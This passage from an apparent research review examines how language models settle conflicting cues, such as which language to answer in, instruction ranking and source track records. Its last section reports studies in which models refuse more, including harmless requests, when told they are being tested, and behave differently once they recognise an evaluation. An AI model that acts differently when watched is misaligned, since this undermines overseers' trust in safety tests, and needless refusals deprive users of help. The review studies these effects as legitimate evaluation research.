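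The third step serves the same purpose as Jiang and colleagues' index. Without it, a model might seem to rely on the text just because the tester removed nearly all of the text's information but only part of the rating's. The version with both changes matters because the two cues are redundant, so a model might do well when either one is removed but fail when both are. If it still does well without both, it must be using something else, such as the name of a product that most people dislike.

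The score also needs a correction for guessing. With 16 categories of image, guessing gives about 6%, but with two kinds of buyer it could give 50%. If *g* is the accuracy of guessing, a better measure is:

retained accuracy = (accuracy after − *g*) ÷ (accuracy before − *g*)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the simple ratio suggests that the model kept 67% of its performance. The corrected figure is 25%.

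Some cues are hard to remove from text. For example, a request has to be in some language, so a tester can't remove the instruction language and keep the request. Often the only practical option is to change the cue's value, which makes conflict items harder to replace.

### Is English the default?

Several findings seem to conflict on whether language models favour English, which shows how difficult it is to establish a stable default.

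| Finding | What the test measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Marchisio and colleagues: some models slip into English | Response language when the prompt calls for another language | Mainly Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models |
| Oh and colleagues: models lean away from English | Response language when the prompt mixes languages and names none | Five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 |
| Moon and colleagues: English system messages are the most effective on average | Whether the higher-ranked instruction prevails | 13 models, including GPT-5 |
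| Zhan and colleagues: English answers succeed most often | Meaning, language and format when the prompt names a language | 20 models |
| Qian and Scherrer: an English signal appears before the content | Effect of replacing internal states during translation | Three base models |
| Zhao and colleagues: English documents have no general advantage | Which documents change a model's answer | Six models |

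Several of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can obey an English system message by writing in Korean, so a model that gives more weight to English instructions doesn't necessarily prefer to answer in English. Zhan and colleagues' result partly reflects how well models write each language. The internal signal comes from models without post-training, on prompts that named a target language. In Nie and colleagues' study, English dominated the middle layers of Llama 3 8B even when the final answer was in the right language, so a model can lean towards English internally without answering in English.

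Even within one kind of test, models do not always score highest in English. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark of following higher-ranked instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 11 points higher in English than in any other language. GPT-5 scored slightly lower in English than in any other language, at 96.1% compared with 98.4% in German. When the task was to protect an access code, six representative models averaged 54.0% with Hindi instructions, the highest of any language, and 50.2% with English ones. Zhao and colleagues found that models shown a false document kept correct names most often in Chinese (16.4%), while on true-or-false questions models were among the most resistant in English and German.

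Only the slips into English and the lean away from it really conflict, since both concern the language of the answer. They differ partly because the studies share no models. Llama 3 70B often slipped into English even when the whole prompt was in another language, but Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, so the slips were a fault of particular models. The models in OLA did not have this fault either, since they almost always answered sentences with Korean grammar in Korean, despite the English phrases in them.

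The prompts also differ, since OLA's always contain a second language and Marchisio and colleagues' single-language prompts do not. A model that had learned to answer in a non-English language whenever one appears would do well on the single-language prompts and badly on many of OLA's. Developers may have taught their models something like this rule while correcting the earlier slips into English. That would explain both findings, but neither study tested it. Post-training can shift a model's choice of language in either direction, as it pushed Llama 3 towards English and two other model families towards Korean.

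Other differences remain unexplained. When a user switched back to English mid-conversation, GPT-5 nearly always replied in English and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever did. GPT-5.1 rarely answered in English when an English question contained a few Chinese phrases. Qwen 2.5 usually did, but less than half the time when the phrases were Indonesian. Neither script nor general ability explains these results. A better test would give one model, at each stage of its training, three versions of the same questions: in a single language, with phrases from another language inserted, and after a change of language mid-conversation. Until such a test is run, a claim about an English default should name the model and the kind of prompt.

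### Whether capability brings stability

Some strong models, such as GPT-5, are close to perfect on simple conflicts. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, the rate at which GPT-5 followed the higher-ranked instruction differed by 2.3 points between its best and worst languages. The gap was 7.6 points for GPT-5-mini and 15.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a low score can also produce a small gap. Qwen3-30B's gap was 5.6 points, but its rates were 20% to 25%, so the rate in its best language was still about a quarter higher than in its worst.

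A score near the ceiling shows task robustness on those items, but harder items may reveal differences again. In Camassa and Shiller's test, GPT-5.2 without reasoning followed a fixed instruction only 10% of the time when scripted replies contradicted it. The model and task differ from those in Moon and colleagues' study, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the low score is a reason not to extend GPT-5's result to every kind of conflict.

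Equally accurate models can also differ in how they use cues. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both scored 100% in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios when a trusted record settled the dispute. Without that record, only GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on which source had the better history. Accuracy on settled questions therefore does little to predict what a model will do when the evidence is incomplete.

Three successive Qwen models with 27 billion parameters suggest that progress on one cue need not extend to another.

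| Model | Effect of text order | Effect of swapping track records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −28.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 points | 0.0 points |

Models should rely on track records rather than the order of the text. The newer models were much less affected by text order, but they made no more use of track records than the older ones. Larger models were not reliably less affected by text order. The effect was 20.8 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 43.7 points in the opposite direction in the 27B version.

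The near-perfect scores may also overstate how much detail these models pick up from the track records. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B picked the better of two unequal records 99% of the time but correctly stated both sources' exact numbers of correct reports only 54.5% of the time. A model that can rank two records may not have the detail it needs to give the difference the right weight.

Some evidence suggests that larger models choose between cues more sensibly. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare pairs of entities by a numerical attribute. The models sometimes followed the numbers they themselves gave for the two entities, but all of them sometimes followed surface cues instead. Larger models were more likely to use their numbers when the two values were far apart, where even rough knowledge is reliable. Capability thus seems to help with particular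 cues, but a tester can't infer a stable default from a model's general ability.

### Signs of being tested as a cue

A test can contain signs that it is a test, a cue that ordinary use lacks. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond when the prompt tells them outright that they are being tested. They placed one of five short introductions before each of 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. One introduction had no notice and served as the baseline. The table shows how much each of the others changed the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over four models and all six languages.

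| Notice before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The provider logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| The provider logs responses and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The conversation is a scored safety test, given as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| The conversation is a scored safety test, stated in plain words | +13.8 | +3.9 |

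The plain statement raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was statistically significant in 23. It averaged 14.4 points in the five Indian languages and 10.6 in English. The statement also made models less helpful by raising refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

A request is no more harmful because someone is scoring the answer, so the notice should be irrelevant to whether a model refuses it. The results count against task robustness, and they also give less reason to trust the predictions of any safety test that a model can recognise. The second notice, unlike the third and fourth, never mentions a test, but it still raised refusals by 4.6 points more than the plain logging notice did.

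The cause is less certain because all three of the stronger notices refer to safety, and the word alone might make a model more cautious. Garg and colleagues could separate the effect of the word from the effect of being tested with two further notices, one announcing a grammar test and the other mentioning safety without any test or review. They also used open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and no reasoning, so the effect may differ in size in the strongest current models.

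The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a model has to work out for itself that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. In one study it cites, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written reasoning about being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models then behaved. In another, Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning was correlated with safer behaviour across models and caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

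The same paper cites a study of 37 open-weight models whose ability to recognise a test depended largely on the benchmark's format. This especially matters for conflict items, because two bare, contradictory instructions look little like an ordinary request. Testers could run each item with and without a notice that it is a test. If a model follows the system message more often with the notice, its score without the notice may already partly reflect its recognising the test.
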